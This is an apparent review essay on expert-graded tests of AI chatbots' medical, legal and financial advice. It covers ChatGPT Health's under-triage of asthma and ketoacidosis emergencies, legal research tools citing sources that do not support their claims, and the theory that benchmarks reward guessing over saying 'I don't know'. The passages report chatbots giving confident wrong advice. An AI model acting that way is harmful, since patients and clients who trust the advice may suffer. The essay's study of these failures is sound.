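Half of the vignettes had a single correct level. On these, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It was right in 93% of answers for patients who could wait weeks and 77% for those who needed a doctor within two days, but in only 35% for patients who could stay at home and 48% for emergencies. In the remaining 52% of emergency answers (33 of 64), it told people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its errors for patients who could have stayed at home were less dangerous, because it sent them to a doctor but never to an emergency department.

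The 64 emergency answers came from four vignettes, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a potentially fatal build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The team later tested four emergencies with classic symptoms (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta), and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Pooling the two sets gives 33 failures in 192 answers, or 17%. A different choice of emergencies would have produced a different rate. One of the journal's reviewers also objected that 16 near-identical variants of a case are not 16 separate tests if the variations hardly change the answer.

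ChatGPT Health's explanations in the failed cases are evidence about whether better self-knowledge would help. The asthma patient was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. His carbon dioxide level was slightly raised, which in an asthma attack can mean that the patient is tiring and will soon be unable to breathe adequately. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health described this as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then wrote that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that he could still speak in full sentences, and it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

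The ketoacidosis answers follow the same pattern. One explanation in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables describes the results as most consistent with early or mild ketoacidosis, and others add that the condition can progress. All the printed answers put the patient in the 24-to-48-hour category, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

So the model had the relevant knowledge, at least in the sense that it could write it down. A confidence score for the statement "this is probably ketoacidosis" would have been justifiably high. The model made its mistake when it went from the finding to the urgency, and only a measure of doubt about the recommendation could have caught it. The required format put the explanation before the letter, so the model had already described the danger when it gave the letter. However, the explanation may not accurately describe how the model made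 its choice, because it could have settled on the letter while reasoning before its reply.

More information did not prevent the error either. ChatGPT Health handled ketoacidosis correctly in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms, but under-triaged 5 of the 16 that also included the laboratory results proving the diagnosis. In those 5 answers, it cited the normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that normal values can anchor the model, but the difference across all four emergency vignettes could be due to chance (56% under-triage with the extra findings, 47% without).

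The reassuring remarks from family and friends had a weaker effect than the published odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. They made no significant difference in cases with one correct answer. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels, the remarks raised the share of shifted answers from 3% to 13%. Nearly all the shifted answers stayed within the acceptable range.

Crisis warnings appeared inconsistently. When a 27-year-old wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line number appeared in all 16 variants, but it appeared in none when the team added normal blood results to the same message. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared at least once in only four, and it appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one. A user who took its absence as a sign of lower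 risk would have been misled.

### Whether the answer format caused the failures

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson quoted in JR Report's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* said people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context rather than take a single response. The test prompt ruled this out by telling the model to rely only on the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

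Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much these instructions matter. They gave the basic variant of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They used the original prompt, the same text without the answer instructions, and a version rewritten in a patient's own words. The models answered the rewritten version once in free text and once with a single letter. Two other language models assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

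The table shows how many answers under-triaged each emergency vignette. ChatGPT Health answered 16 variants of each, while the six models answered the basic variant twice. A range means the two judging models disagreed.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free text | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
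| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The same six models under-triaged 17% or 50% of the emergencies, depending on how they had to answer. The judges placed every failed free-text answer in the 24-to-48-hour category, although the wording was more urgent than that label implies. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, the advice was for the patient to check his glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. The scale has no level for "today", and the judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions,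 so they placed such replies one step below an emergency.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn a claim from an earlier version of the paper that natural wording restores the models' performance. They had based it on a separate set of scenarios, which language models generated under a physician's direction. On the asthma case in that set, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. On the Mount Sinai vignettes, free text looked worse than a single letter. Across all 60 vignettes, the difference was much smaller, with 79% accuracy for free text and 84% for a single letter on the same rewritten messages.

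The reply shows that the 52% figure changes with the test format, but not that the advice was safe. The models gave new answers in each format, so the difference may come partly from a real change in what they recommended and partly from a change in scoring. Format is also unlikely to explain the symptom-only asthma case, because most answers in every format stopped short of recommending the emergency department. Either the models all tend to underestimate the urgency of this case or the answer key is too strict. The physician who audited a sample of the answers thought the key was too strict, but she co-authored the reply, just as the physicians who set the key co-authored the original study.

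Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergencies in their basic variants. That comparison overstates its performance, because the basic variant of the symptom-only asthma case is the only one of 16 that ChatGPT Health got right.

One of their side experiments supports the original worry about reassurance. Claude Opus 4.6 sent the symptom-only ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in all eight variants without a reassuring remark from family or friends, but in only one of the eight with one. GPT-5.2 sent the patient there in all 16 variants. These are small numbers, but a frightened person might include such a remark in the hope of hearing that they can stay at home.

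The scoring ignored a useful way in which the free-text answers expressed doubt. About 60% made the advice depend on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. A patient who reads "Go now if your ketones are high" can see what is uncertain and how to resolve it, but a confidence figure of 70% shows neither. Such advice protects only patients who have a meter, take the reading and act on the result. Neither study observed what a patient would do next.

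For the same reason, neither can establish how often such tools under-triage real emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect ordinary users to fare worse than their tidy vignettes suggest, because people leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice, as an Oxford trial with members of the public found. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask real patients for what they left out. Both effects are plausible, and they would shift the rate in opposite directions. Estimating a real-world rate would also require knowing which emergencies people bring to the chatbot, which a test built on two conditions cannot show.

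### Harm from what the advice leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) graded whole management plans rather than a single triage decision. Its benchmark starts from 100 questions that family doctors and other generalists at Stanford sent to specialists about real patients, altered to protect privacy. The team listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9, according to how far its benefit outweighed its harm and how serious it would be to get it wrong. A model made an error if it recommended a harmful action or failed to mention a vital one, and the error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given that action the most extreme rating.

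A language model did the final marking by matching each plan against these ratings. It agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. The current results cover 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Most of the testing took place in May and June 2026.

Advice from these systems could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical search tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that did nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model.

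That 37% matters for proposals to make models abstain more often. A model that declined every question would never recommend a dangerous drug, but without other help, its patients would be worse off than those of the weakest model tested. A doctor can still call a specialist when a model declines to answer, but a person without a doctor may have no other source of advice.

The omission figure needs careful interpretation because the marking was strict, and a step that a plan implied but did not state often counted as missing. Many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the referring doctor. Wu and colleagues caution that the rates describe their selected cases and are not rates of harm in clinics.

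Some omissions also had little to do with a lack of knowledge. The general-purpose models scored better when the prompt asked for a complete plan, which means they could produce relevant items that they otherwise left out. Similarly, ChatGPT did not mention the possibility of a stroke unprompted to the Swiss patient with double vision. To catch an omission, a model would have to judge whether its whole answer is complete, and none of these tests measured models' confidence in the completeness of their answers.

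In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had suffered a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, made a commission error by advising a slower infusion with preventive medicines, along with counselling about the high risk of a worse reaction. As in the asthma case, the answer stated the danger, but the recommendation did not follow from it.

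Wu and colleagues also had models check advice before it was given. Review by another company's model worked better than self-review by an average of 2.6 percentage points, although the strength of the final reviewer mattered more. A second model tends to make different mistakes, so it can catch some that the first repeats. The gap is small, but it suggests that self-checking is not the only way to reduce dangerous answers, and perhaps not the best.

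The same paper includes a randomised study in which 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six cases, some with GPT-5.4 available and some without AI. Access to AI improved their plans, but the physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions, and they scored below the best models working alone.

### When information is scarce

A study in JAMA Network Open helps explain why models that pass medical examinations can still give poor advice. It tested 21 models on 29 clinical vignettes. The models were weak at listing possible diagnoses when they had little information, but strong at naming the final diagnosis once they had all of it.

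The results of the triage studies are mostly consistent with this. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that adding laboratory results and vital signs raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, although the result for emergencies was the opposite. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the six models given the original prompt placed 87% of the vignettes with such data in the accepted range, compared with 77% of those with symptoms alone.

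People at home consult a chatbot before anyone has examined them or taken blood. They need a list of possibilities that includes the dangerous ones, or a question that would narrow the list. A benchmark that gives the model a complete case file and asks for one diagnosis tests a later, easier stage, so a high score is little evidence that the chatbot would help someone at home with chest pain. Early on, even an excellent doctor should be uncertain because the facts do not yet determine the answer, and a model that gave a single confident diagnosis at that point would be overconfident even if it turned out to be right.

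### Tests of newer models

The best recent comparison concerns breathing problems, where ChatGPT Health did worst. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026 on 150 patient questions about respiratory health, which the models answered in ordinary prose. Two respiratory physicians marked the answers against standards fixed beforehand, without knowing which model had written them.

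| July 2026 | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage of high-risk questions | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Same clinical answer when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The under-triage rates are far below 52%, but they do not measure progress since January because the questions, the urgency scale and the answer format all differed. Only 50 questions were high-risk, and ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of them (8%), so its true rate for questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Xiao and colleagues deliberately made a third of the questions high-risk, which is probably much more than the share among everyday queries. The test does establish that mid-2026 models still told some people who needed an ambulance or an emergency department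 to seek less urgent care, even when the models could answer freely.

The last row of the table shows that the same question could get a clinically different answer in a new conversation about ten days later. This inconsistency would be a useful warning, but a person who asks only once doesn't see it. Asking repeatedly would not catch every error. ChatGPT Health gave the same recommendation in 15 of the 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma case, and that recommendation was wrong according to the physicians' key.

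*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a narrower test of mid-2026 chatbots, examined 44 answers about injuries to a structure of cartilage and ligaments in the wrist. Eight answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but none met the definition of potentially harmful advice. Error rates on a low-risk subject like this one cannot be used as rates of harm, and hedging on all eight statements would not have prevented any injuries.

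### Confidence in the graded answers

Expert graders assess what an answer recommends but rarely record how certain it sounds, and most of these studies did not collect a confidence figure from the model. Readers therefore cannot tell which wrong answers were confident and which came with a usable warning.

The ChatGPT Health test is an exception because its prompt also asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100%. In their published response to a reviewer, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that confidence averaged 79.3% when ChatGPT Health chose the right urgency level and 76.1% when it chose the wrong one. Higher confidence did not predict a right answer among variants of the same vignette, and they conclude that the ratings are not informative.

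That conclusion is a little too strong. Most variants of a vignette received the same answer, so the comparison within vignettes had few differences to measure, and its margin of error was wide. Someone who asks about a single problem would also benefit from a rating that only separated hard cases from easy ones, and the 3.2-point gap suggests the ratings did this slightly. If both sets of ratings followed a bell curve with the spread that Ramaswamy and colleagues report, the AUROC would be about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

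Under the same assumption, a rule that withheld every answer rated below 78% would have stopped about 59% of the wrong recommendations, but also about 44% of the right ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues add that a rating requested in an examination-style prompt depends on the prompt's wording, so ChatGPT Health might have given different ratings if asked differently.

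## Expert-graded tests of legal and financial advice

Legal and financial answers depend far more on place and date than medical ones do. Diabetic ketoacidosis is an emergency in every country and was one ten years ago, but someone with an unpaid contract debt generally has six years to sue in England and five in Scotland, and a government budget can change a tax rate overnight. Graders therefore have to specify the place and date before they can mark an answer. A model can state a rule correctly and still be wrong because the rule has changed or applies somewhere else.

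Personal facts matter in medicine, law and finance, but a doctor can get many of them from an examination or a blood test. Whether someone should pay off a mortgage early or invest the money depends partly on how they would react to losing a third of the investment, and no test measures that precisely.

The errors also differ in how easy they are to check. Looking up an invented case usually takes minutes, although this check briefly failed for Varghese, the fictitious decision in Mata v. Avianca. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis at first imported its full text because Judge Castel had attached a copy to his ruling. They removed it within days, and both now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented cases. Checking whether a real case supports a claim takes longer because it requires reading the case. Finding an exception that an answer left out can mean repeating the research,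 and there is no source to check a poor investment plan against.

### Research tools that retrieve real cases

Legal publishers responded to language models inventing cases by offering tools that retrieve documents from a legal database before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim on Lexis+ AI and two tools from its rival Thomson Reuters.

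The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so they could not later drop questions the tools answered well. Some questions asked for a general rule, some depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law, and 22 contained a false assumption. The tools answered the questions between March and May 2024, and the researchers marked every answer by hand. A second marker, who had not seen the first marks, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

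Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three and leaves out the incomplete answers.

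| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17–18% | about 46% |

GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, but less than the publishers had promised.

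Ask Practical Law AI gave no complete answer to 62% of the questions, yet nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues think it answered so few questions because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. Its refusals therefore probably depended more on what those articles covered than on which answers were likely to be wrong.

Many of the hallucinations involved real documents. Westlaw's tool cited Robers v. United States for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite in that case. It also produced the claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. In a trial question before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave a legal standard for abortion cases that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that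 described the old standard and that Lexis marked with a positive symbol, so a reader who quickly checked the link and symbol would have been reassured.

Such errors can arise because a judgment, besides giving the court's decision, sets out the losing side's arguments and the lower court's ruling, sometimes to reject them. A search that matches wording can retrieve the right judgment, but the model can then take the wrong part of it as the law. In one answer, Westlaw's tool presented the defendant's position, as described in the judgment, as the court's own. Magesh and colleagues found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw hallucinations, while poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI.

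A confidence score would catch these errors only if it measured whether the case supports the claim, rather than whether the case exists. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) points out that tests of legal models rarely check this for individual claims. The problem is also common in court filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations, in which 933 of 2,203 matters (42%) include a real authority that does not support the claim.

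Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw's database flagged as overruled, but left the rules from those cases in its answers. If they are right, the system had a usable warning about the rule but didn't show it to the reader.

Magesh and colleagues did not measure confidence. They also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so its answers do not show how much it would normally hedge. The tools have changed since 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about applying the results to current versions. But the risk remains. Demir describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

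### Newer models on open research questions

The most informative 2026 test of newer models is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered its 413 questions about American law. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and reference answers, which took about four hours per question. In one question, a Virginia haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers that no longer hold their temperature. The manufacturer has gone bankrupt, and the lease makes the payments unconditional. The models had to say whether the company can stop paying. Where the law might change, the question also gives a date.

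Each question has about nine criteria. An answer counts as fully correct only if it meets all of them and every citation leads to the authority it names. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions. Drozdov and colleagues also tested the models without tools, so that they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

| Model | Fully correct, with tools | Partial credit, with tools | Fully correct, no tools | Partial credit, no tools |
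|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 42.6% |

The gap between partial credit and full marks arises partly because full marks require meeting every criterion. A model that independently met each of nine criteria 90% of the time would meet all nine on only 39% of questions. But in about 41% of the failures, the answer missed a criterion with the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion.

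The results without tools are more worrying for anyone who asks a chatbot that doesn't search. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 63% of the available credit from memory, enough to look competent, but fewer than one in eleven of its answers were fully correct.

The models had a 28.7% success rate on questions that depended on whether a rule was still valid, close to their overall average of 27.2%. However, they had search tools and often an explicit date, and a member of the public may supply neither. Questions that required reconciling several authorities were harder, with a success rate of 20.4%. Family law had the lowest success rate of any area, at 14.9%, and many people with family disputes have no lawyer to catch the mistakes.

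Lawyers wrote the marking criteria, but GPT-5.4 applied them. On a sample of 341 criteria, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers 87% of the time, slightly more often than the lawyers agreed with one another. The test has no score for lawyers answering the same questions, so it doesn't show whether a person would score higher than 42.9%. An earlier Vals AI study did include lawyers. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products were more accurate than the lawyers, although the three biggest legal research platforms did not take part.

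Scores have risen since the paper. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard (2026) with 55.8%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Opus 5, both with 55.3%. These percentages correspond to 116 and 115 correct answers on the benchmark's 208-question test set, so they are not directly comparable with results on all 413 questions. The best models score about 88% on Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard. Most LegalBench tasks give the model the text to analyse, whereas someone with a legal problem usually doesn't know which text matters.

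Drozdov and colleagues did not measure confidence, and they leave to future work whether models express uncertainty, ask for clarification or defer to a person at the right times. They do warn about tone, saying that a fluent, well-organised answer can look authoritative when its main conclusion is wrong.

### When no listed case is right

Demir tested whether models abstain when the right authority is missing. The test uses CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from American judgments. Each excerpt cites an earlier case but omits the summary of what that case decided, and the model has to choose the summary from five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the summaries is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 excerpts, Demir replaced the right summary with a similar one from an unrelated case, which made "none" the correct answer. Unlike the medical experiment with deleted options, this test gives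 the model a correct way to decline.

Six ordinary language models chose a wrong summary in 38% to 86% of those cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, an old model, did worst. When the right summary was present, each model rejected it less than 8% of the time, so they leaned heavily towards giving an answer. Most were small or inexpensive, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at a low setting, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

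The most cautious system was Jev, which returns a probability for each option and writes no text. It chose a wrong summary in 30% of the cases where none was right, but rejected the right summary in 26% of the others. A lawyer might accept that trade, since an unnecessary rejection leads to an extra search, while a wrong citation can reach a judge. Demir also found that accepting Gemini's answer only when a model of Jev's type agreed halved Gemini's wrong citations. A second model had likewise caught errors that the first missed in the medical management plans.

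The answer key came from the court's own wording, so no experts had to grade the results. In the main test, the ordinary models were not asked how confident they were, so the results do not show whether their stated confidence would have identified the wrong choices.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners with city rules. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) recounts that it ran on Microsoft's AI service and that the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot said employers could take workers' tips, landlords could turn tenants away because of their source of income, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The chatbot also could not correctly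 state the minimum wage.

Journalists chose these questions and checked the answers against the law. Their reports establish that an official service gave unlawful advice, but they provide no error rate. The reports call the answers confident, which again describes tone and is not a measurement. The technology is also several generations old.

After the errors were reported, New York City kept the chatbot online and added a notice telling visitors not to use its answers as legal or professional advice, which left business owners with little reason to use it. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city also improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. Limiting questions is a crude form of abstention, but unlike the notice, it can prevent a dangerous answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot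 "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget saving. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

### Everyday money questions

The British consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools in September 2025 and published the results that November in a press release, *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. It asked each tool 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of them, so Which?'s experts marked 228 answers in all.

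Perplexity scored highest with 71% and Meta AI lowest with 55%. ChatGPT, the most widely used, scored 64%. These scores combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included whether an answer gave clear warnings, so they do not measure the share of answers that were wrong. They also cover all four subjects, not only money.

One question deliberately included an error, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" when the limit on new money paid into these tax-free British accounts was £20,000 a year. ChatGPT and Copilot gave investment advice without correcting the figure, and someone who followed that advice could have broken the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the extra £5,000. Meta AI had the worst overall score,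 so users could not have predicted from the overall ranking which tools would catch this mistake.

ChatGPT failed to check the question's assumption about the ISA limit. The limit is easy to find, and ChatGPT might well have stated it correctly if asked directly, though Which? does not report trying that.

Laughlin called some of the advice overconfident and was surprised by how rarely the tools recommended consulting a professional on legal and financial questions. The graders took warnings into account, but nobody measured the models' confidence.

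Which? ran a second test in 2026, covering only personal finance. It put 15 common questions to the free versions of five tools, and its researchers marked each answer out of 100.

| 2026 test | Accuracy | Honesty | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 69% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 65% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 69% | 60% |

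Perplexity fell from first place to joint last, but the two tests used different questions on different subjects, so the drop is weak evidence that it got worse. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results when OpenAI tested it with search turned on. Both objections are reasonable, but the individual errors are still informative because each has a different cause.

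Copilot and Google AI Overviews quoted rates of capital gains tax, the tax on profits from selling assets, that had not applied since October 2024. Better self-knowledge might not have helped, because a model trained mainly on text written before the rates changed may assign a high probability to the old ones. Both tools also draw on web pages, but an outdated page can stay online for years and look as authoritative as a current one. Checking the date of the source would help more than a confidence score. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal tasks, found that OpenAI's GPT models also cited repealed or outdated statutes.

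When the researchers asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, they did not mention that they were in Britain. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, but British insurers usually ask about at least the past two to five years. Someone who followed the answer might fail to declare a condition and discover the problem only when making a claim. Their replies could have included a question about which country the person lived in.

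The tools were better at asking for personal facts. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for details including their salary and deposit, while the two Google tools at first asked only about salary. A mortgage calculation plainly needs an income, so an unstated income may be easier to notice than an unstated country.

ChatGPT also invented a savings product when asked for the best rates, which a customer would discover when trying to open the account. A grader decided the honesty mark by judging the answer, and Which? did not collect a confidence figure from any of the tools.

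### Investment advice without an answer key

Experts can disagree about how much of someone's savings belongs in shares, so a test of investment advice can't simply mark answers right or wrong, as Which? could with a tax rate. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses consistency as its standard. Advice should not change much if the person's circumstances and underlying preferences stay the same, whatever the best advice might be.

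The study focuses on risk tolerance, the amount of potential loss that a client says they can accept. Advisers commonly ask about this in a questionnaire, but the same person may answer differently on different days. Earlier research cited in the study found that a language model's advice responds about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice does. A small change in a client's answer can therefore cause a large change in the portfolio a model recommends.

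Suppose a woman with £20,000 describes her risk tolerance as moderate on Monday and fairly high on Thursday, and a model recommends putting 40% in shares the first time and 70% the second. Her situation is the same, but the second recommendation moves £6,000 from safer investments into shares. If a human adviser responded a third as strongly, the shift would be £2,000. These invented amounts illustrate the effect that the study was designed to measure across 77,014 model replies.

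A client who asks only once doesn't see this instability. The model might not have reason for doubt either, since each plan could be reasonable given the client's answer. The uncertainty is in how the client describes herself. A cautious adviser could ask the question in several ways, or show how the plan would change if the answer were one step higher or lower.

*Same Person, Different Advice* compares each model's advice with other advice from the same model, and does not test whether the advice is right. It also does not measure harm, because it examines only the recommendations, not what happened to anyone's savings.

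## Theory: why models guess, and when an adviser should decline to answer

In the medical audit by Tiller and colleagues, five chatbots declined only two of 250 questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical account of why models answer so readily. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech. Nature published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

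Their account covers both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text, and they prove that this produces some false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. In post-training, developers adjust the model to be accurate and helpful, but judge it mostly by tests on which guessing scores better than admitting ignorance.

### Why true text can produce false statements

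Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Someone presents a statement, and the model has to label it valid or invalid. Half the statements are true ones drawn from the kind of text the model trained on, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task if researchers read off the probability it gives each statement and set a cut-off, labelling as valid everything above 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. The model's mistakes on this task then set a minimum for its mistakes when it writes:

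$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of generated statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ is the share of statements the model mislabels. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the real text.

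Suppose a model has never seen a particular person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so every date counts as invalid. That label is correct for the 364 false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half of the test, so the model mislabels 50% of the test. No date is above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is zero, and the minimum error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

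A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements. This is consistent with the formula because the model's $\delta$ would be large, since it would put all its probability on a reply that the training text seldom contains. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero by rewarding the model for matching the text. Kalai and colleagues call a small $\delta$ a weak form of calibration, but it concerns how often statements occur in text. In the ordinary sense, a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Their proof doesn't rule out an adviser that is well calibrated in this sense and declines to answer when its confidence is low.

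Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training text. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer the missing ones. They conclude that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, which for a billion birthdays and a $\delta$ of zero would lower the figure to about 19%. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it many times.

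This argument explains only some of the bad advice in the case records and graded tests. It can account for errors about the dose of a rarely used drug or an obscure local by-law. It does not explain the ketoacidosis case, because medical texts discuss the condition constantly and ChatGPT Health described it correctly before understating the urgency. It also explains invented references poorly, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Published works usually appear in many places, so few should be facts that a model saw only once in training, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. The same may be true of court decisions, many of which later judgments cite repeatedly.

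### Why grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever the answer has any chance of being right. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing averages a quarter of a point by picking one at random.

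Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real user requests out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 because it fails to help, while a fair reply containing invented facts could score 5 or 6.

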